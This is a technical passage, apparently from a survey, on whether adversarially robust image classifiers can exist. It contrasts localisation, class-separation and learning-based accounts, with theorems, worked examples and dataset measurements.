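The sets may even overlap a little. In an example from the 2023 paper, pixel values run from −1 to 1, and each class fills a thin slab across the whole cube. In class 1 the first value is within e^{−α}/2 of zero, in class 2 the second value is, and all the other values are uniform. The slabs cross where both values are close to zero. With δ = 0, the share of either class that lies within 2ε of the other slab is

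γ = 2ε + e^{−α}/2.

For ε = 0.05 and α = 10, the theorem therefore gives a classifier with a robust risk of at most 10%. Thinner slabs hardly change this, since raising α from 10 to 1,000 lowers the bound by about 0.002 percentage points. The bound depends mainly on how much of each class lies near the crossing. The rule "class 1 if the first value is closer to zero than the second" does better than this construction, with a robust risk of 7%, because it is attackable only within about √2·ε of the crossing.

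Pal and colleagues suspected that the 2ε in the definition was a weakness of their proof, and that a better classifier might need only ε. But ε is not enough in general. Suppose that two equally common classes each consist of a single image, and the images are 1.5ε apart. Neither lies within ε of the other, so the relaxed condition would hold with δ = γ = 0. But the point halfway between them is within 0.75ε of both, and any label a classifier gives it is wrong for one of the images, so every classifier has a robust risk of at least one half.

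### An example on the sphere

Pal and colleagues used an example on the surface of a sphere, with distances measured as angles in radians, to show how such data escape the impossibility theorems. Class 1 lies entirely within 0.1 of a fixed point P, and its density at angle θ from P is proportional to 1/sin^{n−2}(θ). The points at that angle form a smaller sphere whose area is proportional to sin^{n−2}(θ), so the two factors cancel and θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1 for class 1. Class 2 is uniform on the rest of the sphere, and the two classes are equally common.

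For a class to which a classifier assigns no more than half of the sphere, Shafahi and colleagues had shown that the share of wrong or attackable points is at least

1 − V·√(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2),

where V is the highest density of the class relative to the uniform distribution. The density of class 1 grows without limit near P. V is therefore infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

The same problem arises with a finite density. If class 1 were spread evenly over its cap in 100 dimensions, V would be about 10^100, and the bound would give no guarantee for any angle below 2.1 radians, more than a quarter of the way round the sphere.

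The classifier in the example has its boundary at the edge of the cap. It is always accurate but not very robust. Points of class 1 are attackable if they lie within ε of the edge. These make up a fraction 10ε of the class, so the overall robust risk is 5ε. At ε = 0.1, every point of class 1 is attackable and the robust risk is 50%, the same as for a classifier that always predicts class 2.

Pal and colleagues obtained a much lower robust risk when they localised both classes. Class 1 is unchanged, the angle of class 2 from the point opposite P is uniform between 0 and a right angle, and the boundary runs along the equator. The robust risk is then ε/π, or 3.2% at ε = 0.1.

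But the weakness of the original example comes from where its boundary is, not from the data. In 100 dimensions almost all of class 2 lies near the equator, far from the cap, so moving the boundary outwards to 0.1 + ε adds almost no error. The table gives the robust risk for n = 100.

| ε | Original classes, boundary at 0.1 | Opposite classes, boundary at the equator | Original classes, boundary at 0.1 + ε |
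|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 3.2% | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 16% | less than 0.001% |
| 0.63 | 50% | 20% | 0.9% |

The example is thus a better argument against inevitability than its first version suggests. With a well-placed boundary, the original classes allow a robust classifier at angles more than six times as large as the cap itself. (Opposite classes gain from a better boundary too, and then have no attackable points at all up to an angle of 0.73.)

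It also shows that a classifier can be robust on a class that is not localised, since Class 2 covers nearly the whole sphere almost evenly. This seems to conflict with the first theorem, which requires every class to be localised if the classes are equally common. The difference is that the first theorem is about a ball, which has an outer surface, while a sphere has no edge.

### How much the first theorem requires

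Most of the first theorem's conclusion follows from the data's distance from the outer surface of the ball. By the margin assumption, all the data lie in the smaller ball of radius 1 − ε, whose volume is (1 − ε)^n times that of the unit ball. This volume shrinks exponentially with n whether or not a robust classifier exists. The theorem improves on this bound only by replacing the volume of the unit ball with Vol(A), which tightens the bound by a factor of ten if A takes up a tenth of the ball.

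Localised classes can lack a robust classifier. If two equally common classes are both uniform on the ball of radius 1 − ε, no classifier can do better than guessing. Yet both classes are localised with exponent nε, provided the definition allows the constant C to be the volume of the unit ball.

The condition is even easier to meet for images, because the pixel cube fills only a tiny fraction of the smallest ball that contains it. For CIFAR-10, the cube has a diagonal of 55.4, so the ball has a radius of 27.7. The cube fills about exp(−0.73n) of the ball, which is 10^-966 for n = 3,072. When the ball is scaled to radius 1, an l2 radius of 0.5, a common choice for CIFAR-10, becomes 0.018. The exponent nε is then 55, and the theorem requires some class to fit into a set about 10^24 times smaller than A.

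Uniform noise on the whole pixel cube already does this, because the cube holds all of the noise and its volume is below the limit as long as A takes up more than about 10^-942 of the ball. (The corners of the cube touch the surface of the ball, but nearly all noise images lie about 0.58 from the centre, so a very slightly larger ball satisfies the margin assumption.) However, the impossibility theorem for the cube implies that if two classes both consist of such noise, at least 85.5% of one class is misclassified or attackable at this radius.

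The size of the ball is also a free choice. In a ball of radius R, measured in pixel units, the required exponent is 0.5·n/R, which falls as R grows. The fraction of the ball's volume that the data occupy falls much faster, as R^{−n}. A larger ball therefore makes the condition easier to satisfy without any change in the data or the classifier. In their MNIST experiments, Pal and colleagues scaled every image to length 1, which puts all the data on the surface of the unit ball, where the margin assumption fails. A slightly larger ball would restore the margin, but the unit sphere has zero volume, so the images would be localised for any exponent.

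The theorem does not carry over directly to the pixel cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate it for a general input space, without the unit ball or the margin, and in that form it is false for the cube. Suppose the first pixel value is at most 0.1 in one class and at least 0.9 in the other, and the data are otherwise uniform. A classifier that checks whether the first value is below 0.5 withstands every change shorter than 0.4. Yet each class fills a tenth of the cube in any number of dimensions, whereas exp(−0.4n) is about 10^-534 for a CIFAR-10 image.

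The inequality of Shafahi and colleagues gives a correct version. Suppose the region A where the classifier answers k fills a share a of the cube. Its complement then fills 1 − a, and expanding the complement by ε leaves safe images with a total volume of at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − √(2π)·ε).

If the classifier is robust on class k, nearly all of the class must fit into this volume. The table shows the limit as a fraction of the pixel cube, and this fraction is the same for any number of pixels.

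| ε | A fills half the cube | A fills a tenth | A fills a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.0056 | 7 × 10^-6 |
| 1 | 0.0061 | 8 × 10^-5 | 1 × 10^-8 |
| 2 | 3 × 10^-7 | 2 × 10^-10 | 3 × 10^-16 |

This condition rules out some distributions, such as uniform noise on the whole cube. In the first-pixel example with ε = 0.4 and a = 0.5, each class fills 0.1 of the cube, close to the limit of 0.158. If a classifier divides the cube equally among ten classes, each class on which it is robust at radius 0.5 has to fit into about half a percent of the cube, which is far from exponentially small.

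The formula is the same inequality that gave the impossibility theorem. The theorem uses it to show that a class with low density everywhere cannot be safe, which is equivalent to saying that a safe class must have high density somewhere. The existence of a robust classifier at one radius therefore implies little about larger radii. For example, if a robust classifier exists at radius 0.5 for a class whose region is half the cube, the highest density of the class must be at least about 9.5 times that of the uniform distribution. If it were exactly 9.5 times, the impossibility theorem would still imply that 94% of the class is misclassified or attackable at radius 1.

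### What survives the test

One reply is that the first theorem becomes much stronger when A is small. If A has the same volume as a ball of radius r, the Brunn–Minkowski argument gives

Vol(A^{−ε}) ≤ (1 − ε/r)^n·Vol(A).

At the scaled CIFAR-10 radius of 0.018, the factor is about 10^-24 for r = 1 but 10^-265 for r = 0.1. A classifier that answers "cat" only in a narrow region around cat pictures would therefore imply a very small volume for cats, but most of that smallness comes from the region A itself, which for r = 0.1 fills 10^-3072 of the ball. The theorem does not guarantee that a robust classifier has such a small region. An ordinary classifier gives every image of static some label, and Pal and colleagues say that their theorem implies little localisation when the region is large.

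The better reply is that escaping the impossibility theorems requires only data for which those theorems give no guarantee and for which a robust classifier demonstrably exists. The second theorem and the sphere example supply such data without relying on the first theorem, so the weakness of the necessary condition does not affect them.

The second theorem also bears on an argument by Mahloujifar and colleagues, who concluded that even a small error rate leaves most of a classifier's inputs close to an error. Pal and colleagues object that people sometimes mistake a badly written 5 for a 6, yet seem very robust to small changes. They call this a slack in the earlier analysis, but the proof is valid for any data with concentration of measure, so the example is instead a reason to doubt that natural images have that property. If people really are robust and still make some errors, those errors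 must lie far from most images, which can't happen when measure is concentrated.

Whether natural images are strongly localised is a separate question. In their conference presentation of the paper, Pal and colleagues called the impossibility results "vacuous for natural data-distributions", which is a stronger claim than either theorem supports. The paper bases this claim on the robustness of human vision, and its argument that the classes are separated also relies on judgement. A change of length 0.1 is unlikely to turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat, so pictures confidently identified as dogs should lie apart from those confidently identified as cats. Pal and colleagues therefore regard the separation condition as mild, and expect MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to satisfy it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the paper's conditions as considerably stronger than researchers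 typically expect of natural images, and consider strong localisation generally intractable to check for such images.

The disagreement is partly about which condition is meant. On the pixel cube, robustness at small radii requires a modest volume. The separation condition is harder to assess because it covers every image a class could produce, including images that no dataset contains.

Pal and colleagues applied the second theorem to data in an artificial setting, where the CIFAR-10 test set was the whole distribution and every image was equally likely. They ranked the images by distance to their nearest neighbour and kept the most isolated ones. As they kept fewer images, the separation grew and the sets covered a smaller share of the data. Each cut-off gives a radius and a robust risk for which a robust classifier exists.

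They note that the result holds only for this finite distribution. A finite set of images has no volume, and distinct images are always some distance apart. A classifier that gives each test image its own small ball is therefore robust for a small enough radius, but it may still be useless for a new photograph.

Pal and colleagues see no conflict with proofs that finding a robust classifier can be computationally hard, because neither theorem supplies a general algorithm. They also do not dispute the impossibility theorems, which hold for data that are spread evenly enough.

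The construction in the second proof is difficult to use because it requires knowing the sets S_k and measuring the distance from any input to each of them. For cats and dogs, these sets may be extremely complicated. Pal and colleagues suggest that modern networks learn approximations of the sets that are accurate enough to classify ordinary photographs but leave errors that attackers can easily find.

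## The view that distance between classes matters, not volume

Two classes can fill most of the pixel cube and still allow a perfectly robust classifier. For example, one class could be uniform on the images whose first value is below ½ − ε, and the other uniform on the images whose first value is above ½ + ε. Together they fill 1 − 2ε of the cube. For ε = 0.1 that is 80%, and each class fills 40% and has a localisation exponent of only 0.92. The rule "class 1 if the first value is below ½" is always right, and no change of length ε or less moves an image from either class across the threshold, so the rule's robust risk is zero in any number of dimensions. The classifier is robust because an empty slab of width 2ε separates the classes.

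The rival to the localisation account holds that whether a robust classifier exists depends on how much of each class lies close to the other classes, and that volume matters only where it affects those distances. Several groups worked out the mathematics in 2019 and 2020, before Pal and colleagues proposed localisation.

### Strong localisation without small volume

The two classes in this example meet every condition of the theorem Pal and colleagues used to prove that robust classifiers exist. Let S_1 and S_2 be the parts of the cube that the two classes occupy. Each set contains all of its own class, and no image from either class lies within 2ε of the other class's set, so δ and γ are both zero. The 2023 definition of strong localisation consists of these two requirements, on probability and on distance. It sets no limit on volume, so the proof applies equally to a set that fills 40%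 of the cube and to a tiny one.

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) states the definition with an explicit volume limit, Vol(S_k) ≤ C·exp(−a). But the guarantee is the same for all values of C and a, including values for which the limit excludes no set, so the existence theorem, despite its name, is about the separation between classes.

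### The lowest possible robust risk for two classes

For two classes, an exact formula gives the lowest robust risk any classifier can reach. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) derived it in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, using the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. Pydi and Jog (2019) gave a simpler proof in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*.

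Suppose the two classes are equally common. Match all the probability of one class with all the probability of the other, and count the share of matched pairs that are at most 2ε apart. Let M(ε) be the largest share that any matching achieves. The lowest possible robust risk is then

R*(ε) = M(ε)/2.

No classifier can do better, because an attacker can turn a cat image and a dog image at most 2ε apart into the same image, and any label for that image is wrong for one of the two originals. If cats are matched with dogs so that a share M of the pairs are at most 2ε apart, the attacker can therefore make any classifier wrong on at least half the images in those pairs.

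To show that a classifier can reach this limit, Pydi and Jog used Strassen's theorem, which implies that 1 − M(ε) is the largest value, over all closed sets S, of

q_1(S) − q_2(S^{+2ε}).

Choose the best S, and let the classifier answer "1" at every point within ε of S and "2" everywhere else. Images of class 1 inside S are then safe, and so are images of class 2 outside S^{+2ε}. The average of these two safe shares is 1 − M/2, which leaves a robust risk of M/2. (If no single set attains the largest value, the risk can still come as close to M/2 as desired.)

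The formula does not include volume. Regardless of how much space the classes fill, the risk can be reduced to zero if M = 0, and no classifier can do better than guessing if M = 1.

For two equally common, strongly localised classes, the same classifier halves the 2023 bound on robust risk to (δ + γ)/2, because q_1(S_1) is at least 1 − δ and q_2(S_1^{+2ε}) is at most γ. For the two crossing slabs from the 2023 paper at ε = 0.05, answering "1" everywhere within ε of the first slab has a robust risk of 5%, compared with 7% for the rule that picks the nearer slab. No classifier can go below 5%, because 10% of each class can be paired with images of the other class within 2ε. An image of class 1 whose second value has size s is paired with an otherwise identical image of class 2 whose first value has size 0.1 − s.

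Sets chosen for their small volume can separate Gaussian classes poorly. One example is two Gaussian distributions in 3,072 dimensions, with standard deviation 1 in every direction and means a distance D apart. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that a flat boundary halfway between the means is optimal and has a robust risk of Φ(ε − D/2). For ε = 1, a distance of 6.1 is enough for a risk of 2% in any number of dimensions.

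Emmanouilidis and colleagues instead derived a condition for strong localisation in which each S_k is an ellipsoid around the mean. In this case the ellipsoids are balls. With δ and γ both at 1%, the balls need a radius of 57 and the means must be about 25 apart. At shorter distances the balls overlap too much, even though a flat boundary still separates the data well. Cutting both balls off with parallel planes, one on each side of the midpoint, reduces the required distance to less than 7, because the planes then separate the classes and the balls only have to limit the volume.

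### An example with four images

Suppose two cat images lie at positions 3 and 9 on a line through the space of images, and two dog images lie at positions 2 and 4. Each of the four images has probability 1/4.

| ε | Best matching within 2ε | M | Lowest robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None | 0 | 0% |
| From 0.5 to just below 2.5 | Cat at 3 with either dog | ½ | 25% |
| 2.5 or more | Cat at 3 with dog at 2, cat at 9 with dog at 4 | 1 | 50% |

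At ε = 1, three of the four images have a neighbour of the other class within 2ε, yet the lowest risk is only 25%. Both dogs conflict with the same cat, which can be paired with only one of them. The best classifier answers "dog" below 6.5 and "cat" above, and errs only on that cat. Counting the images with a close neighbour of the other class would therefore overstate the risk.

Calculating M on a finite dataset means finding the largest set of conflicting pairs that share no images, a standard problem with fast algorithms. By the König–Egerváry theorem, the number of pairs in this set equals the minimum number of images a classifier must give up on to resolve every conflict.

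### More than two classes

With three or more classes, knowing which pairs of images an attacker can make identical is not enough to determine the lowest possible risk. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification…*, consider three equally likely images from different classes. Suppose an attacker can turn any two of them into the same image, but not all three. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels is right half the time, so the lowest risk is 50%. A classifier without randomness can classify only one of the three correctly under attack, so its risk is 67%. If the attacker can turn all three into the same image, randomness does not help and the lowest risk is 67%.

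Dai and colleagues calculate the optimum with a linear program that assigns each image a probability of a correct answer under attack and maximises the average. The probabilities can add up to at most 1 for any group of images from different classes that an attacker can turn into the same image. The number of groups grows so fast that the researchers could solve the full problem only for three classes, and for ten they calculated upper and lower bounds. At an l2 radius of 3, CIFAR-10 has about 3 million conflicting groups of three images and 10 million groups of four, but including them did not change the lower bound. At the radii used in practice, pairwise distances therefore contain nearly all the relevant information about these datasets.

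### Measured distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart differently labelled images are in four datasets. For every training and test image, they found the l∞ distance to the nearest training image of another class. Restricted ImageNet is a selection of ImageNet photographs in nine classes. The last column gives the same measurement for the training images after random relabelling.

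| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Training to training, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

With the original labels, every distance exceeds 2ε. Yang and colleagues measured the distances after removing a handful of images, including a house number that appeared twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and three photographs labelled as both cat and dog. They also proved that if all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, assigning each input to the nearest class gives perfect accuracy under changes of size r. Like the optimal-transport formula, this theorem requires no assumption about volume.

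Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the minimum risk for classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, using 2,000 training images per class. Under l∞, the minimum for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was almost always zero until ε reached 0.5. At that radius an attacker can turn any image uniform mid-grey, and the risk jumps to 50%. For CIFAR-10, the minimum was zero up to about 0.2. Pydi and Jog used classes 3 and 5, with up to 5,000 images per class. On CIFAR-10, where these classes are cats and dogs, the minimum risk stayed at zero up to an l∞ radius of 40/255, five times the usual 8/255.

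On the full ten-class training sets, Dai and colleagues found a minimum risk of zero at an l2 radius of 2, which means that no two training images from different classes are within distance 4 of each other. At the same radius, the best certified classifiers of the time had error rates of 44% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10. Conflicts between images in the datasets cannot explain errors that large.

The random labels weaken the case for treating these distances as a property of the classes. Yang and colleagues emphasise that relabelling reduces the smallest distances, but on MNIST and CIFAR-10 they still exceed 2ε, so even meaningless labels pass the test. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from a training image to its nearest differently labelled neighbour is 0.479 with the true labels and 0.476 with random ones. Much of the measured separation is therefore between individual images rather than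 classes, because two pictures nearly always differ strongly in at least one of their 3,072 values, whether or not they show the same kind of object.

### What a finite sample can show

A minimum risk of zero on a sample does not prove that the classes lie apart. Suppose the images in both classes are random noise, drawn uniformly from the pixel cube for CIFAR-10 images. The labels are meaningless, and every classifier has an error rate of 50% even without an attacker. Two such images are typically 22.6 apart in l2. With 5,000 images per class there are 25 million pairs across the classes, but the closest pair is about 21 apart, so the minimum risk on the sample is zero for every ε up to about 10. Under l∞, the closest pair is about 0.93 apart, more than four times the distance measured for CIFAR-10. The chance that two random images lie within an l2 distance of 1 is less than 10^-3465, so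 no dataset could show the overlap.

The bias always makes classes look further apart than they are. On any sample, the minimum risk is no higher than the sample risk of the classifier that is best for the whole distribution, and the average of that sample risk over many samples is the true minimum. A clearly positive minimum on a large sample is therefore good evidence of a real limit, but a minimum of zero is only weak evidence that a robust classifier exists.

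Photographs vary in far fewer ways than static, which makes samples of them more informative. If the data have d degrees of freedom, halving the typical distance to the nearest neighbour takes about 2^d times as many images, or about a million times as many for d = 20.

Test images provide some further evidence. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lies within 2ε of a training image from another class, so with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.03% of new images from the same source are that close. Yang and colleagues accept that the full classes may come close to each other, but infer that close images are too rare to appear in test sets. This separation supports high robust accuracy on those test images. The networks that Yang and colleagues trained with access to the test images classified 99.99% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack. But a new image that is far from every image of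 another class in the 50,000-image training set may still be close to some other image of that class that the source could have produced.

Pydi and Jog also warned that the minimum risk for the true distributions may not be zero. They replaced each image with a cloud of Gaussian noise and calculated a new lower bound. For CIFAR-10 at an l2 radius of 3, the minimum risk rose from zero to at least 25%. However, the standard deviation of the noise was half the average distance between images of the two classes. With that much noise, even the best test for telling apart two images at the average distance would err 16% of the time without an attack. A typical noise vector is also about 28 times as long as that distance. The 25% bound therefore applies to images that are almost entirely noise, and is weak evidence about photographs.

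More recently, Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, proved two central limit theorems for the minimum risk calculated from a random sample, in a general model that penalises the attacker for each change. The first describes how the estimate varies around its own average, which gives error bars but does not remove the bias. The second describes how it varies around the true value, but applies only to a smoothed version of the risk. They also bounded the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate. Such results could eventually allow papers to report confidence intervals where they now report only an estimate of zero, although estimates of this kind generally become much harder in high dimensions.

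The localisation account has a similar measurement problem because, as Emmanouilidis and colleagues point out, its sets are only implicit and their parameters are hard to estimate. Neither account shows that training can find a robust classifier where one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) illustrates the difference between the existence of such a classifier and the ability to find it through training, using a family of distributions that all allow 100% robust accuracy.

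### When separation forces small volume

A defender of localisation can reply that the example with the empty slab works only because ε is small. In high dimensions, almost every point is close to any large set, so classes that are far apart must be small. On this argument, the separation condition implies a volume condition, even if the proof doesn't state one.

The inequality of Shafahi and colleagues makes the argument precise for l2 changes on the pixel cube. If two classes lie more than 2ε apart, a robust classifier exists, and it assigns at most half of the cube to one of them. The limit on safe images then applies to that class, so the smaller of the two can fill at most

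Φ(−√(2π)·ε)

of the cube. The table compares this limit with two actual pairs of classes for images the size of CIFAR-10's. One pair has a gap in the first value, as in the opening example. The other consists of dark and bright images, with a gap in average brightness. The figures are the share of the cube that the smaller class fills.

| ε | Upper limit | Gap in the first value | Gap in average brightness |
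|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.401 | 0.400 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 0.265 | 0.250 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 0.0061 | Impossible | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 3 × 10^-7 | Impossible | 2 × 10^-12 |

The reply fails at ε = 0.1, where two separated classes can fill 80% of the cube between them. It is weak at 0.5, a common radius for CIFAR-10, since two classes of 4% each are possible. From about ε = 1 it holds, because the smaller class must then fill less than 1% of the cube. These limits do not depend on the number of pixels. The volume shrinks roughly as exp(−πε²), so a volume that is exponentially small in n requires an ε that grows as √n. For a CIFAR-10-sized image, separation forces the volume below e^{−n/10}, or about 10^-133, only when ε reaches about 10. (Under l∞ the usual radii are too small for the reply to work, since a gap of 16/255 in one value still leaves 94% of the cube for the classes.)

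One class can have a huge volume even when ε is large. For example, one class could be uniform on the images within distance 1 of the solid mid-grey image, and the other uniform on all images more than 5 away from it. The gap of 4 allows a perfectly robust classifier at ε = 2. A random image typically lies 16 away from mid-grey, so the second class fills nearly the whole image cube. With several classes, separation at large ε forces all but one to be small.

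The distance account can therefore include high-dimensional geometry. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) combines the two, using optimal transport and the geometry of the class distributions to derive lower bounds on the error of any classifier under attack. Large distances between classes imply that all but one class have small volumes, but classes can also have small volumes with no distance between them, as when two classes divide a small cube.

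If the classes of CIFAR-10 were 4 apart in l2, as its training images are, all but one of the ten would fill less than 3 × 10^-7 of the pixel cube. The two accounts would then agree about photographs at ε = 2, although distance would still be the reason a robust classifier exists. At ε = 0.5, separation alone would allow much larger classes, so evidence that photographs occupy tiny volumes would require measuring the volumes directly.

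## The view that the obstacle is learning, not existence

If a robust classifier exists, we still need to explain why real networks are so vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) gives three possible explanations. Finding a robust classifier may take too much data or too much computation, or researchers may not yet have found the right algorithm.

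One explanation for why current algorithms don't produce robust classifiers is that training corrects a network's answers only at or near the training images. If natural images form a thin set, almost every direction leads off it, and nothing in the training data controls what the network does there. The small volume that makes robust classifiers possible in Pal and colleagues' argument could therefore also make ordinary networks fragile.

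### Weights that training never changes

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves a version of this argument for a simple network with n inputs and m hidden units. Unit i computes a weighted sum w_i·x of the input, replaces it with zero if it is negative (the ReLU function), and multiplies the result by a fixed output weight of +1/√m or −1/√m. The output N(x) is the sum of these results, and its sign is the predicted class. The weights w_i start as random Gaussian numbers with variance 1/n, and gradient descent then adjusts them. The main assumption is that all data lie in a flat subspace P, with ℓ directions perpendicular to it.

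Each step of gradient descent changes w_i by a combination of training images. These images all lie in P, so the part of w_i perpendicular to P keeps its random starting value throughout training. This part has no effect on the output for any image in P, but its squared length is about ℓ/n, which is close to 1 if the data are thin, and an attacker can exploit it.

Melamed and colleagues showed that at any image in P, the gradient of the output in the perpendicular directions very probably has a length of at least

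√(kℓ/(2mn)),

where k is the number of active units, those whose weighted sum is not negative. For CIFAR-10, 98 principal components account for 90% of the variance. With inputs of that size, a 98-dimensional subspace and half the units active, the gradient is at least 0.49.

They also constructed an attack. If an image has a positive output, the attacker adds the perpendicular parts of all units with negative output weights and subtracts those of all units with positive ones. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so each unit responds mainly to its own term. The weighted sums rise in the units that vote against the current answer and fall in the units that vote for it, until the answer flips. Apart from its sign, the same direction works for every image in P. The change needs a length of at most

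8√2·N(x)·(m/k′)·√(n/ℓ),

where k′ is the number of active units that vote against the current answer. It moves the image away from the data of both classes alike, so it does not make the image any more like the other class.

As n grows, this attack becomes very small compared with an image of length √n. Training almost stops once the least certain training images have outputs of about (log n)², so N(x) stays small for them. At realistic sizes the guarantee is much weaker. The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·ln(m²n), which allows no more than eight hidden units for CIFAR-10-sized inputs. If a quarter of the units are active and push the output away from the answer, the bound on the attack's size is about 46·N(x), while √n is about 55.

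Melamed and colleagues proved that two changes to training reduce the problem:

- **Smaller starting weights.** If the weights start with standard deviation β, the perpendicular gradient is very probably at most β√(2kℓ/m). Setting β to 1/(n√2), which for CIFAR-10-sized inputs is 78 times smaller than usual, limits the gradient to 1/√n, or 0.018.
- **Weight decay.** A penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of the weights multiplies the perpendicular part by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size. With η and λ both at 0.01, about 44,000 steps achieve the same reduction.

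These theorems bound the gradient at the data, which is a proxy for robustness, not a certified radius. In experiments with three-layer networks on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller initial weights made both unrestricted attacks and attacks perpendicular to the data subspace harder. They had little effect on the difficulty of attacks within the subspace.

Real images do not lie exactly in a flat subspace. About 5% of CIFAR-10's variance lies outside its first 216 principal components, so training does adjust the weights in the other directions a little. Melamed and colleagues left curved data as an open problem.

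### Directions that help in training and hurt under attack

In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) doubted that the unchanged weights are the main cause. If training continues to convergence, the trained part of the weights grows without limit and the random part becomes negligible.

Haldar and colleagues model the data as clusters. Each cluster varies in only a few directions, which all clusters share, and has its own random offset in the full input space. The offsets help distinguish the clusters, so training builds them into the weights. An attacker can then create an adversarial example by pushing an image along a combination of these offsets. Haldar and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network trained to convergence on clusters with nearly perpendicular centres is accurate on new data with high probability but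 still has such adversarial examples. The l∞ size of the attack goes to zero as the gap between the number of input values and the dimension of the clusters grows.

Under l2, the bound on the attack falls only to a constant, which is no smaller than the bound for attacks along the clusters. Much of the l∞ result therefore comes from spreading a change of fixed length over more values, which shrinks the change to each value in proportion to 1/√n. The offsets also carry information about the class, so the result does not quite show a network behaving arbitrarily where it has no data.

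An experiment with MNIST gives more direct evidence about training. Haldar and colleagues added a uniform grey border to every digit; a three-pixel border raises the number of input values from 784 to 1,156. The trained networks became easier to fool as the border widened, under both l2 and l∞ attacks. The border pixels are constant during training, so their weights only add a constant to each unit's sum, but an attacker can change those pixels. A classifier that ignores the border is exactly as robust as before, so the lowest possible robust risk stays the same, and no limit on all classifiers can explain the loss of robustness.

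### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed a model of how the boundary between two classes forms. They assume that natural images lie near a manifold, a possibly curved surface of low dimension. This can be pictured as a flat horizontal sheet in the middle of a box, with cats and bowls of guacamole arranged on it like the squares of a chessboard. In their model, the boundary lies almost flat along the sheet, dipping just below the cats and rising just above the guacamole, rather than forming vertical walls between the squares. A cat needs only a tiny vertical push to cross it, even if the nearest guacamole is far away.

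Shamir and colleagues divide training into two phases. The boundary first moves close to the manifold, and then slowly forms dimples that put each training image on its correct side. Steep changes in the network's confidence perpendicular to the manifold make this easier because the dimples can then be shallow. They observed both phases in synthetic data with two or three dimensions. For a ResNet-50 network trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell rapidly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated. This is weaker evidence for the first phase, because the distance was already small before training.

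The model also explains an odd earlier experiment. Researchers altered images of cats until a network classified them as guacamole, altered images of guacamole until it classified them as cats, and trained a second network on the altered images with these wrong labels. The second network still classified many ordinary cat images correctly. Suppose the first network's boundary lies a distance ε below each cat image, and the attack moves the image down by 2ε. The second network must place its boundary above the altered image, and if it leaves a margin of ε, the boundary lies where the first one did, with the original image on the correct side.

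To test the model on real images, Shamir and colleagues used autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct images, to estimate the manifold near each test image. They compared unrestricted l2 attacks with attacks confined to the manifold or to the directions perpendicular to it. Perpendicular attacks were only 1% to 3% longer than unrestricted ones. The table gives the length of attacks within the manifold as a multiple of the unrestricted length. The last column gives the multiple expected if the network's gradient pointed in a random direction, which is √(n/k) for a k-dimensional manifold.

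| Dataset | Input values n | Estimated dimension k | Measured multiple | Random gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

The multiple was larger than for a random gradient only on CIFAR-10. A random gradient already points almost entirely off the manifold, so the experiment gives little reason to think that networks favour directions off it. But the results show that networks are sensitive to changes that are irrelevant to telling natural images apart, because the multiple would be 1 for a classifier that responded only to changes along the manifold.

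The attacks within the manifold also changed recognisable shapes, opening the loops of an 8 to make it resemble a 2 or reshaping a plane's wings to resemble a bird's, whereas the perpendicular attacks looked like faint noise. This difference supports the idea that many adversarial examples exploit changes that people rightly ignore.

### The region that a network assigns to a class

If nothing constrains a network's behaviour away from the data, it may confidently assign a class to a vast number of images that don't look like anything. Salvatore and colleagues measured this in 2026. They defined a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all images to which a network gives that class a probability above 0.9. They sampled it by starting from uniform random noise and repeatedly changing the image to raise the class's probability, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1, until the probability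 passed 0.9.

They estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ_j of the samples along their principal directions and equals

(Σλ_j)² / Σλ_j².

If the samples vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 20. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the share of samples with r₂/r₁ above μ is μ^{−d}, so a high dimension makes the two distances nearly equal. This method underestimates high dimensions when samples are limited.

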